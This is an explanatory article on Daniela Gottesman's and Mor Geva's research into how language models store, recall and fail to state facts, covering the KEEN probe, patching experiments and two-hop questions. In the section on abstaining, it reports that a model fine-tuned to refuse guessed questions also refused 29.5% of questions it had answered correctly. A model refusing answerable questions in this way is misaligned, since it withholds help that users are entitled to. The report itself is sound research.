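# Daniela Gottesman's research on how language models store and recall facts

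## Gottesman's papers and how a language model recalls a fact

Daniela Gottesman, a researcher at Tel Aviv University's Blavatnik School of Computer Science, studies how language models store and recall facts. A language model is a program that continues text. Given "Napoleon was born in", a large one will usually supply "France". It learned this fact from its training text and stores it somewhere among billions of numbers. Gottesman works with Mor Geva, a co-author of all six papers below. Geva is an assistant professor at the same university and a visiting researcher at Google Research, according to Tel Aviv University's page *Dr. Mor Geva*, and runs a laboratory for interpretability, the attempt to explain what neural networks compute internally. In *How AI language models 'think'*, an essay for general readers, Geva explains that such work is needed because a learning algorithm sets the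 model's numbers, so the people who built the model have no simple way to know what it has learned.

Most of Gottesman's papers concern entities, the named people, places, works and organisations that facts are about. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced KEEN, which estimates how much knowledge a model stores about an entity before the model generates any text. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied questions that require two linked facts. Ido Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues built PopVQA (2025) to compare how models answer questions when an entity is named and when it is shown in a picture. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) released a set of models and the annotated text they were trained on, so that researchers can trace a fact from the text into the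 model.

Two of the papers have little to do with stored facts. In one, *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) studied soft prompts, which are lists of numbers used in place of written instructions and tuned by training to prepare a model for a task. Their method, InSPEcT, gets the model to turn a soft prompt into a readable description of the task. Prompts that worked better tended to yield more accurate descriptions.

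In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The models could usually spot rambling or off-topic reasoning when asked to judge it, but performance fell sharply when the researchers inserted the same text into the models' own reasoning. Larger models recovered worse than smaller ones from short off-topic passages.

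The authors and venues below come from the *Daniela Gottesman* and *Mor Geva* pages of the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Among the venues, EMNLP and ACL are conferences, "Findings" are their companion volumes, and TACL is the association's journal.

| Paper | Co-authors besides Geva | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and Geva (KEEN) | none | EMNLP 2024 |
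| *Hopping Too Late* | Eden Biran, Sohee Yang, Amir Globerson | EMNLP 2024 |
| Ramati and colleagues (InSPEcT) | Dana Ramati | Findings of ACL 2025 |
| PopVQA | Ido Cohen, Raja Giryes | ACL 2025 |
| Yang and colleagues (unhelpful thoughts) | Sohee Yang, Sang-Woo Lee, Nora Kassner, Sebastian Riedel | Findings of EMNLP 2025 |
| *LMEnt* | Alon Gilaie-Dotan, Ido Cohen, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Marius Mosbach, Ori Yoran | TACL 2026 (preprint September 2025) |

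As of December 4, 2026, *LMEnt* was the only 2026 paper the Anthology listed for Gottesman and Geva together. Gottesman's public record consists of research papers, apparently with no separate body of essays, interviews or other commentary.

### From tokens to an answer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In Gottesman and Geva's example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, cuts "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". "Napoleon was born in" therefore becomes six tokens in six positions. Napoleon is the subject, so "oleon" is the last subject token.

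The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them, and passes these lists up through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48. Researchers call the list for one token at one layer a hidden representation. Each layer computes new representations from the ones below by addition. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule is:

h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ − 1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

Here ℓ is the layer number and i is the token's position, so h(ℓ, i) is the hidden representation of token i after layer ℓ, and h(ℓ − 1, i) is its representation after the previous layer. The term a(ℓ, i) is the output of attention, the part of a layer that carries information between positions, and m(ℓ, i) is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. All four are lists of numbers of the same length, and the plus signs mean that they are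 added number by number.

Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The position of "in" can draw on the whole prompt, but the position of "oleon", which can draw on "N" and "ap", is the earliest where the model has the full name. The words "was born in" come later and can't influence that position, so the information that builds up there has to be about Napoleon in general.

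The MLP multiplies its input by a grid of learned numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second grid. Many researchers treat this as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the input triggers part of the first grid and the second grid supplies the content associated with that pattern. Geva likens the retrieval to looking up a definition in a dictionary.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the representation at the final position, "in", by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. This gives every token a score. The model converts the scores to probabilities and outputs "France" if its score is high enough. So the model's information about Napoleon has to move from the "oleon" position to the "in" position by the end of the last layer.

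### Where the fact gathers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the points in this grid of layers and positions that matter most for recalling a fact. They used 1,000 factual statements and the largest GPT-2. A typical prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They ran each prompt normally and saved every hidden representation. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens at the input, which made the right answer less likely. They ran it a third time with the same noise, but restored the saved representation at one layer and one position and let the computation continue.

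The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just one of the hundreds of representations, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. Restoring the late layers at the final position also helped, as expected, since the model's output is computed from that position. The new finding was the effect at the last subject token in the middle layers. Most of that effect came from the MLPs. Restoring their output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

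This technique is a form of patching, which means copying a hidden representation from one point in a computation to another to see what changes. *Hopping Too Late* relies on it. When a patch restores the answer, the model can evidently use the information in the representation, because the researchers changed nothing else.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) later studied how the fact gets from the name to the end of the prompt, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In their account, applied to Napoleon, MLPs in the early layers add many pieces of stored information about him to the representation at "oleon", including his birthplace. Separately, information about the kind of fact needed passes from "was born" to the final position, "in". In higher layers, attention at "in" extracts "France" from the enriched representation at "oleon".

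They tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. To trace the movement, they blocked the final position from drawing on chosen earlier positions, in one band of neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%. That effect peaked at earlier layers, so information about the relation arrives before information about the subject.

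Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection to see what the last subject token holds by then. This method uses the model's final output matrix to turn a hidden representation from an intermediate layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For Iron Man, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's included "NFL" and "quarterback". They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, ignoring common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions they checked. Setting the early MLP outputs at that token to zero cut the share by about 88% in GPT-2, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

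Vocabulary projection is convenient because it needs no extra training. But the matrix it uses belongs to the last layer, and Geva and colleagues warn that the projection only approximates what a representation holds, especially in the early layers. Some of the rise in the share could therefore come from the method itself. They doubt that this explains all of it, partly because the share kept growing in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

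The evidence for the extraction step is good but less complete. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was the top-scoring token in the output of attention at some layer. The researchers saw no such extraction by attention in the rest. For the MLPs, the figure was 31.3%. When attention extracted the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the projection of the subject's representation, so attention was selecting it over many higher-ranked tokens.

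Facts are also stored in more than one kind of component. Meng and colleagues had pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. Geva and colleagues found a role for earlier MLPs, and in 30% of GPT-2's extractions they also found an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way? (2025)* confirmed that early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models, but found facts concentrated more in attention in models built like Alibaba's Qwen family. The detailed account of what MLPs and attention each do is therefore best read as a description of GPT-type models.

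### Reading a fact off the representation

If the birthplace is already present at "oleon", a fairly simple calculation might be enough to get it out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried a linear one:

o = W s + b

In this formula, s is the hidden representation at the last subject token, and o is an estimate of the last-layer representation from which the model produces its answer. W is a grid of numbers and b is a list of numbers, both fixed for a given relation, such as "plays the instrument". Hernandez and colleagues estimated W and b by measuring how the model's output shifts when s changes slightly and averaging over eight examples, rather than by fitting them to a list of correct answers. They then scaled W up by a constant because the raw estimate was too weak.

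Hernandez and colleagues covered 47 relations, and in 48% of them the formula reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could correctly name the heads of 69 companies. A linear method's failure to recover a fact therefore does not prove that the model lacks it. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

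Gottesman and Geva drew on this result for KEEN, which is a probe. Probes are small predictors trained on hidden representations to read off some property. For example, one could train a probe on the last tokens of many people's names to predict their countries of birth. If it succeeds on names that were not in its training set, the representations contain that information. But a probe can partly learn the task itself, which makes the network appear to encode more than it does. Hernandez and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier work: comparing the probe with one trained on a control task, and limiting how much training it gets.

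Even if a method correctly reads information from inside a model, the model may not use that information. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then let the model complete the sentence a third time. The model got all of these facts right without the distraction, but with it, the true answer was the top prediction only 2% of the time. Their formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time, so the fact was often still readable when the model predicted something else.

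To find out whether the model could use what the formula picked up, they had to edit the model's representations. For example, GPT-J associates Miles Davis with the trumpet and Cat Stevens with the guitar. They ran the formula in reverse to calculate a change to Davis's representation that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", put the changed representation into the model, and checked the output. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the formula had matched the model's ordinary answers.

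A failed patch is also hard to interpret, because the information may be missing or the researcher may have copied it to the wrong place. InSPEcT patches a soft prompt's representations from one layer into a chosen layer of a separate run. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts (2026)* reports that most pairs of layers produce nonsense, so researchers have to search all of them, which means 1,024 combinations in the 32-layer models that Ramati and colleagues used.

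## Estimating what a model knows about an entity from its name alone

Gottesman and Geva asked whether the hidden representation of the last subject token shows how much a model can recall about an entity. Their probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), turns this representation into a score between 0 and 1. They trained versions of KEEN to predict two quantities.

KEEN uses an entity's name to predict two measures of what a model knows about it. QA accuracy is the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. When the model writes a text about the entity, FActScore is the share of the text's claims that a reference source, here Wikipedia, supports. Measuring these directly usually means asking the model every question, or having it write the text and then checking each claim. Pythia 12B, an open research model with 12 billion parameters, had a QA accuracy of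 0.67 over 12 questions about George Washington and a FActScore of 0.74 over 35 claims. It named Washington's father correctly but wrote that Washington attended the College of William and Mary, which Wikipedia does not support.

### How KEEN computes a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "This document describes [s]", with the entity's name in place of [s]. The opening words keep the name out of the first position, where representations are often distorted.
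2. Take the hidden representations of the last subject token at three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up. In a model with 32 layers, these are layers 23, 24 and 25.
3. Rescale every number in these representations so that its smallest value across a set of entities becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Then average the three layers into a single list, z.
4. Multiply each number in z by a learned weight, add up the results, and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1.

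In symbols, the last step is:

score = σ(θ · z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the list of weights and σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Without the sigmoid, the probes tended to give every entity a score near 0.5. Each model needs its own probe, which is trained by adjusting θ to minimise the squared difference between the score and the measured QA accuracy or FActScore.

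In two of the models, Gottesman and Geva also tried other layers. The first three layers worked less well, the last three worked about equally well, and averaging five layers did not improve the results. KEEN needs only one pass through the model for each new entity. Gottesman and Geva estimate that asking the questions takes 5 to 27 times as long.

### How well the scores match

For the QA test, Gottesman and Geva sampled 3,472 entities from PopQA, an existing question set. They generated an average of about 5.3 questions per entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using templates for 42 relations such as birthplace, director and composer. For the test on generated text, they used biographies of 500 people from the FActScore dataset. In both tests, they trained on 65% of the entities, used 15% to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 20%.

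The table gives the correlation of each predictor with QA accuracy. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. "Page views" is the popularity of the entity's Wikipedia page, and "attention output" is a similar probe trained on the output of attention in the last layer.

| Model | Page views | Attention output | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
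| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A correlation of 0.64 means that a straight-line fit accounts for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variance in QA accuracy between entities. A score like this can usefully sort a large collection of entities into better and worse known, but it is a rough guide to any single one. KEEN's scores also tend to be too high for entities the model knows little about and too low for those it knows best.

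Even a perfect probe could not predict some of the unexplained variation, because the target, measured accuracy, depends on which questions are asked. If a model could answer exactly half of all possible questions about an entity, its measured accuracy on five questions would typically miss 0.5 by about 0.2.

On generated text, KEEN's correlation with FActScore was 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and 0.77 for Pythia 12B. These figures are less certain than those for QA, which rest on 694 test entities. The p-value reported for Vicuna, about 4 in a million, suggests a sample of roughly 40 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.81.

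The predictions of a probe trained only on QA accuracy correlated with FActScore at 0.60 to 0.62, although the two datasets shared almost no entities. So KEEN's signal does not depend on the question format.

KEEN's lead over popularity is less clear than it appears in the table. Page views are very uneven, so a few famous entities can dominate a correlation based on raw counts. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of the counts, KEEN stayed ahead in every case, but only by 0.66 to 0.65 on Vicuna's generated text.

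### What the probe picks up

To see what the scores depend on, Gottesman and Geva trained a second version of KEEN on vocabulary projections, so that each learned weight corresponds to a readable token. This version's correlations were within 0.01 of the original's. They then trained a smaller probe on only the 50 most influential tokens, which lowered the correlation with QA accuracy by 0.04 to 0.11.

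Tokens that raise the score are mostly meaningful words or stems, such as "Senator" and "Quantum" in Pythia 12B or "Movie" and "athlet" in Vicuna 13B. Tokens that lower it are often numbers, abbreviations or fragments such as "lys" and "istol". In Pythia, the US senator Rand Paul scored 0.84 on "Senator", compared with 0.41 for the average entity. Pythia answered 55% of the questions about Paul correctly, compared with an average of 35%. In Vicuna, the film *Friday the 13th Part 2* scored 0.76 on "Movie", compared with an average of 0.31. Vicuna answered 88% of the questions about the film correctly, compared with an average of 45%.

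Gottesman and Geva read such tokens as signs of clusters of knowledge, and the fragments as possible signs of "holes". But the examples also fit a probe that only recognises what kind of thing a name refers to. If Vicuna is good at questions about films, such a probe can do fairly well on film names without detecting whether the model knows a particular film.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well this kind of shortcut works. They predicted whether LLaMA-3 8B would answer a question correctly, using only a much smaller language model's representation of the question. The smaller model has no access to LLaMA-3's knowledge. They compared these predictions with those of a probe on LLaMA-3's own hidden representations.

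They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On a set of short factual prompts, the outside predictor reached 0.83 and the probe 0.89. These figures fell to 0.58 and 0.70 when the test questions came from different subject areas than the training questions. In the test closest to KEEN's, LLaMA-3 had to explain an entity. The outside predictor reached 0.69 and the probe 0.85, falling to 0.62 and 0.69 on new subject areas.

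Seo and colleagues did not test KEEN, but KEEN's random split puts the same kinds of entities in the training and test sets, and none of its baselines uses only the name or the category. Some of its correlation with QA accuracy may therefore come from category, and the published results don't show how much. Category can't fully explain KEEN's scores, because an entity's score rises when the model trains on text about it, while its name and category stay the same.

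There is further evidence that probes like this pick up something specific to the model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the last token of trivia questions, before the model had answered. They also trained a predictor on a separate OpenAI model's representations of the question text. On new trivia questions, the text-based predictor did better for five of the six models. On other factual questions, the probe did better. For instance, when Llama 3.3 70B was asked which country a city is in, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the text-based predictor. On mathematical word problems, the same probe did no better than chance.

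Work from 2026 on other tasks gives mixed results on whether a model's hidden states predict its success better than the text does. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.66 for prompt length, though length is a weak baseline. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) used four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises, to predict whether a model would write a correct conclusion. When the researchers transferred the predictors to new conditions, these measures beat every hidden-state probe applied before the answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden representations taken 48 tokens into the model's reasoning predicted success much better than surface features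 of the text did (0.76 against 0.52), but across questions they did not beat every predictor that read the text itself.

### Probes for entities and probes for answers

Many related probes score a single answer or statement, while KEEN gives an entity one score for all questions about it. The most similar work is *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which also looked at the last token of the entity's name. It applied sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden representation down into a small number of active features, to Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features were active almost only for entities the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for entities it couldn't. One feature of the second kind was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan".

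Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features to test whether the model uses them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse questions about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about a made-up player. These experiments provide causal evidence that KEEN's correlations can't, although they concern a simpler distinction between known and unknown entities.

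Other probes use an answer as well as the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let the model respond freely and trained probes at different tokens to detect errors. On trivia questions with Mistral 7B Instruct, a probe at the end of the question had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a probe at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. The probe in *Inside-Out* (2025) takes a question and any candidate answer, so it can be used to compare several candidates.

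*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing. With Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method that compares the meanings of several sampled texts. The probes also worked on text written by other models, so they can't be measuring only what the writing model knows.

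| Work | What the probe takes in | When it runs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and Geva (KEEN) | The entity's name | Before any question | QA accuracy or FActScore for the entity |
| Ferrando and colleagues | The entity's name within a prompt | As the model reads the name | Whether the model knows the entity |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | A whole question | Before the answer | Whether the answer will be right |
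| *Inside-Out* | A question and a candidate answer | Once there is a candidate | Whether the candidate is right |
| Orgad and colleagues | A question and the model's answer | After the answer | Whether the answer is right |
| Obeso and colleagues | Each token of a long text | During writing | Whether the token belongs to an invented entity |

Probes that judge answers also don't always work well on new material. Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, but on other tasks they rarely did better than the model's output probabilities. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier results on true and false statements only partly held up, and that probes still did poorly on statements generated by the model.

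In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to reading such probes as detectors of truth. They separated two kinds of error. A model with no information about an obscure person may guess a birthplace. But a model may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago. To tell these errors apart, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the output changed. A large change meant that the error depended on associations with the subject.

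Cheang and colleagues then trained a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, using the same kind of input as KEEN: hidden representations of the last subject token at three neighbouring layers. For LLaMA-3 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 when the wrong answers were guesses and 0.65 when they came from strong associations. Using only the subject's popularity gave 0.87 and 0.48. Association errors made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of those on the most popular subjects. The researchers conclude that hidden representations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true.

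This result is consistent with KEEN's purpose, which is to estimate how much a model can recall about an entity. KEEN's input is the same whatever follows the name, so it can't distinguish "Obama studied in Chicago" from "Obama was born in Chicago". But the result is a reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee of accuracy, because strong but misleading associations could also raise the score.

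### Abstaining, retrieval and further training

Gottesman and Geva suggest that developers could use KEEN to decide when a model should decline to answer, when it should look something up, and what it should learn next. To test part of the idea behind the first use, they searched the answers of Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B for phrases such as "I'm not sure". KEEN's scores were lower for entities about which the models hedged more often, so the models may hedge based on information similar to what KEEN uses. But the researchers did not test how many errors a model would avoid, and how many good answers it would lose, if it declined to answer whenever the score was below some threshold.

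Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B to refuse questions on which it had been guessing. The model then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. It refused only 28% of questions it had answered wrongly because of strong associations.

A low KEEN score could trigger retrieval, which means fetching relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, but Gottesman and Geva did not test this. *Fast or Better?* (2025) describes earlier methods that use hidden representations from intermediate layers to decide whether a given question needs retrieval, and notes that they are impractical when a company keeps its model's internals private. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) makes the decision between the steps of a long chain of reasoning. Neither paper tests KEEN, and both approaches are finer-grained than KEEN, which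 would give Napoleon the same score whether the question was about his birthplace or an obscure detail of his career. But because KEEN's scores don't depend on the question, a developer could compute them once and store them.

Fine-tuning LLaMA2 7B on text about 20 entities raised both their KEEN scores and their QA accuracy. The researchers sampled these entities from the test set rather than choosing them for their low scores, so it remains untested whether training on low-scoring entities is a better use of effort than training on others.

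### Where a single score falls short

A score of 0.55 for Napoleon means the model should get a little over half of such questions right, but it doesn't show which ones. Gottesman and Geva point out that the model might not know which military academy he attended, for example. They propose separate estimates for different aspects of an entity, such as Napoleon's military career.

Even complete information about which facts a model knows would not predict all of its errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists and separately asked them about the fact that ruled out the wrong one and the fact that supported the right one. In 61% of the cases where one configuration of Anthropic's Claude chose the wrong scientist, it answered both separate questions correctly, so it usually had the facts it needed but failed to apply them. It answered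 both incorrectly in at most 5.5% of those cases.

KEEN cannot score a question that has no entity, such as "How does exercise influence mental health?" When a question does have one, another program first has to find it in the text. Names can also be ambiguous. KEEN's test entities include "Beck", "Reds" and "Recovery", and the prompt "This document describes Reds" does not indicate whether "Reds" means the film or a sports team, while a question about the director of *Reds* would make clear that it means the film.

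The KEEN experiments used models from 2019 to 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters. Cheang and colleagues tested the same type of input on LLaMA-3 and a newer Mistral model, but they predicted whether single answers were correct, so their results do not show whether KEEN's correlations with QA accuracy hold for those models.

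## Facts a model holds but fails to state

A model encodes a fact when its hidden representations contain the information, even if it doesn't express the fact by stating it in an answer. QA accuracy measures only expressed knowledge, while a probe like KEEN uses the hidden representations, so their results can differ.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues turned this distinction into a measurement. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers, gave every answer a score, and computed:

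K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

They calculated K with several scores. Some used only the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to an answer, and measured expressed knowledge. Another used a probe on the model's hidden representation of the question and answer together, and measured encoded knowledge. If the probe's K is clearly higher than every output-based K, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

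One of the researchers' questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

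Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K averaged 40% higher than the best output-based K. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Larger models seem to have the same problem. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26% to 34% directly. When they can reason first, they still miss 11% to 12%. Three of Gottesman's papers examine how a model loses a fact while producing an answer.

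### After fine-tuning

Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities, changing less than 0.5% of the model's parameters each time. They then measured QA accuracy and KEEN scores for the target entity and 256 others, using the probe they had trained before fine-tuning.

For the targets, accuracy rose by an average of 0.16 and KEEN score by an average of 0.18. Accuracy fell for the other entities, which is a common side effect of further training. Gottesman and Geva write in their introduction that the KEEN scores of these other entities "tend to decrease", but in their analysis they report that the scores stayed "relatively constant".

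If the scores stayed level while accuracy fell, the model might still encode the facts but no longer express them. To test this, Gottesman and Geva took one of their fine-tuned models, trained on text about a person named Adil Shamoo, and selected 85 other entities whose accuracy had dropped by at least 5% but whose KEEN scores had not. Average accuracy for these entities had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while their average score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49.

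They then asked the fine-tuned model questions about these entities and copied hidden representations from layers 20 to 23 into layer 30, the second to last. They did this in two ways:

- **Into the same fine-tuned model.** They copied only the representations of the subject's tokens, so that the last layers could read them as they were before the later fine-tuned layers had processed them. Accuracy rose by 0.24, to within 0.01 of its original level on average.
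- **Into the original model.** They copied the representations of all tokens, so that the original LLaMA2 did the last part of the computation. Accuracy rose by 0.27, to within 0.03 of its original level.

Gottesman and Geva conclude that the later layers of the fine-tuned model suppress information that the middle layers still encode. If so, a model that stops stating a fact may still encode it, which matters for unlearning.

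The tests support this for the entities they covered, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose the 85 entities because they showed the gap, so the averages don't indicate how common it is. They also counted a question as correct if patching from any of four layers produced the right answer, which gave the patched model four attempts at each question. For the entity "Recovery", accuracy was 0.17 in the original model, 0 after fine-tuning, and 0.50 or 0.67 after patching. Patching evidently did more than restore the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, and the same four attempts might have raised the original model's accuracy too.

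### Two linked facts

A model can also fail to use a fact when a question requires it to find another fact first. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it, the model has to work out that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Each fact is a "hop", and Lennon, whom the prompt never names, is the bridge entity.

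The researchers built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model might guess "Yoko Ono" without recalling that Lennon performed the song, because her name often appears near its title. They therefore removed a query if the model still answered correctly when part of it was left out, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This left between 70,000 and 75,000 queries for each of six models. From these they sampled queries the model answered correctly, and queries it got wrong although it could answer each hop separately.

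They used Patchscopes, a method Geva helped develop, to find out where Lennon appears in the computation. They took the hidden representation of the last token of "Imagine" at some layer and inserted it into a different prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, "x". If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the representation encoded him. They looked for Yoko Ono in the same way at the final token of the query. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The layer shown is the average layer at which the entity first appeared.

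| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, at the end of "Imagine" | found in 46%, layer 8.9 | found in 46%, layer 11.9 |
| Final answer, at the end of the query | found in 74%, layer 13.5 | found in 40%, layer 17.2 |

The bridge entity, Lennon, appears first, and the answer follows several layers later. The researchers found that information moves from "Imagine" to the end of the query mostly in the middle layers, between these two steps. This suggests why a model can store both facts and still fail. It identifies Lennon in the early layers but looks up his spouse in later layers, which may not store that fact.

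In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared about three layers later in the failures than in the successes, as this explanation predicts. The bridge entity appeared later in the failures in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with back-patching. They ran a failed query, saved a hidden representation from a later layer, and ran the query again with that representation inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. The early layers could then process a representation that might already contain Lennon. Depending on the model and the token, this produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures. In Llama 3 8B, it corrected 39% of failures at the last token of "Imagine" and 47% at the final token of the query.

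These figures count a query as fixed if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source is later than the destination, and some of them could produce the right answer by luck. The results therefore show what the model could do with the right intervention, but they don't provide a usable method, because choosing the right pair requires already knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues make the same point and expect that letting the model write out its reasoning would work far better.

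### Later work on linked facts

Biran and colleagues expected longer chains to work in a similar way. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this with up to four hops in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), using the same Patchscopes setup. With two hops, they also found the bridge entity before the answer. But on four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in later layers selects among them. The step-by-step account is therefore best supported for two hops.

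Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts, which rules out shortcuts from earlier training. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes such failures to fine-tuning, which stores a fact as an answer to produce, while the second reasoning step needs it as information about an entity. When the researchers wrote facts into the model as information about entities, it combined them more often than facts it already knew.

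Performance also depends heavily on the kind of bridge. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

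Newer models are much better than older ones at answering two-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. The scores for Opus and Gemini include a boost from meaningless extra tokens after the question, which give a model more positions to compute with. Without them, Gemini scored 46%. Greenblatt could not turn off Gemini's reasoning directly, so there is a small chance its score is too high.

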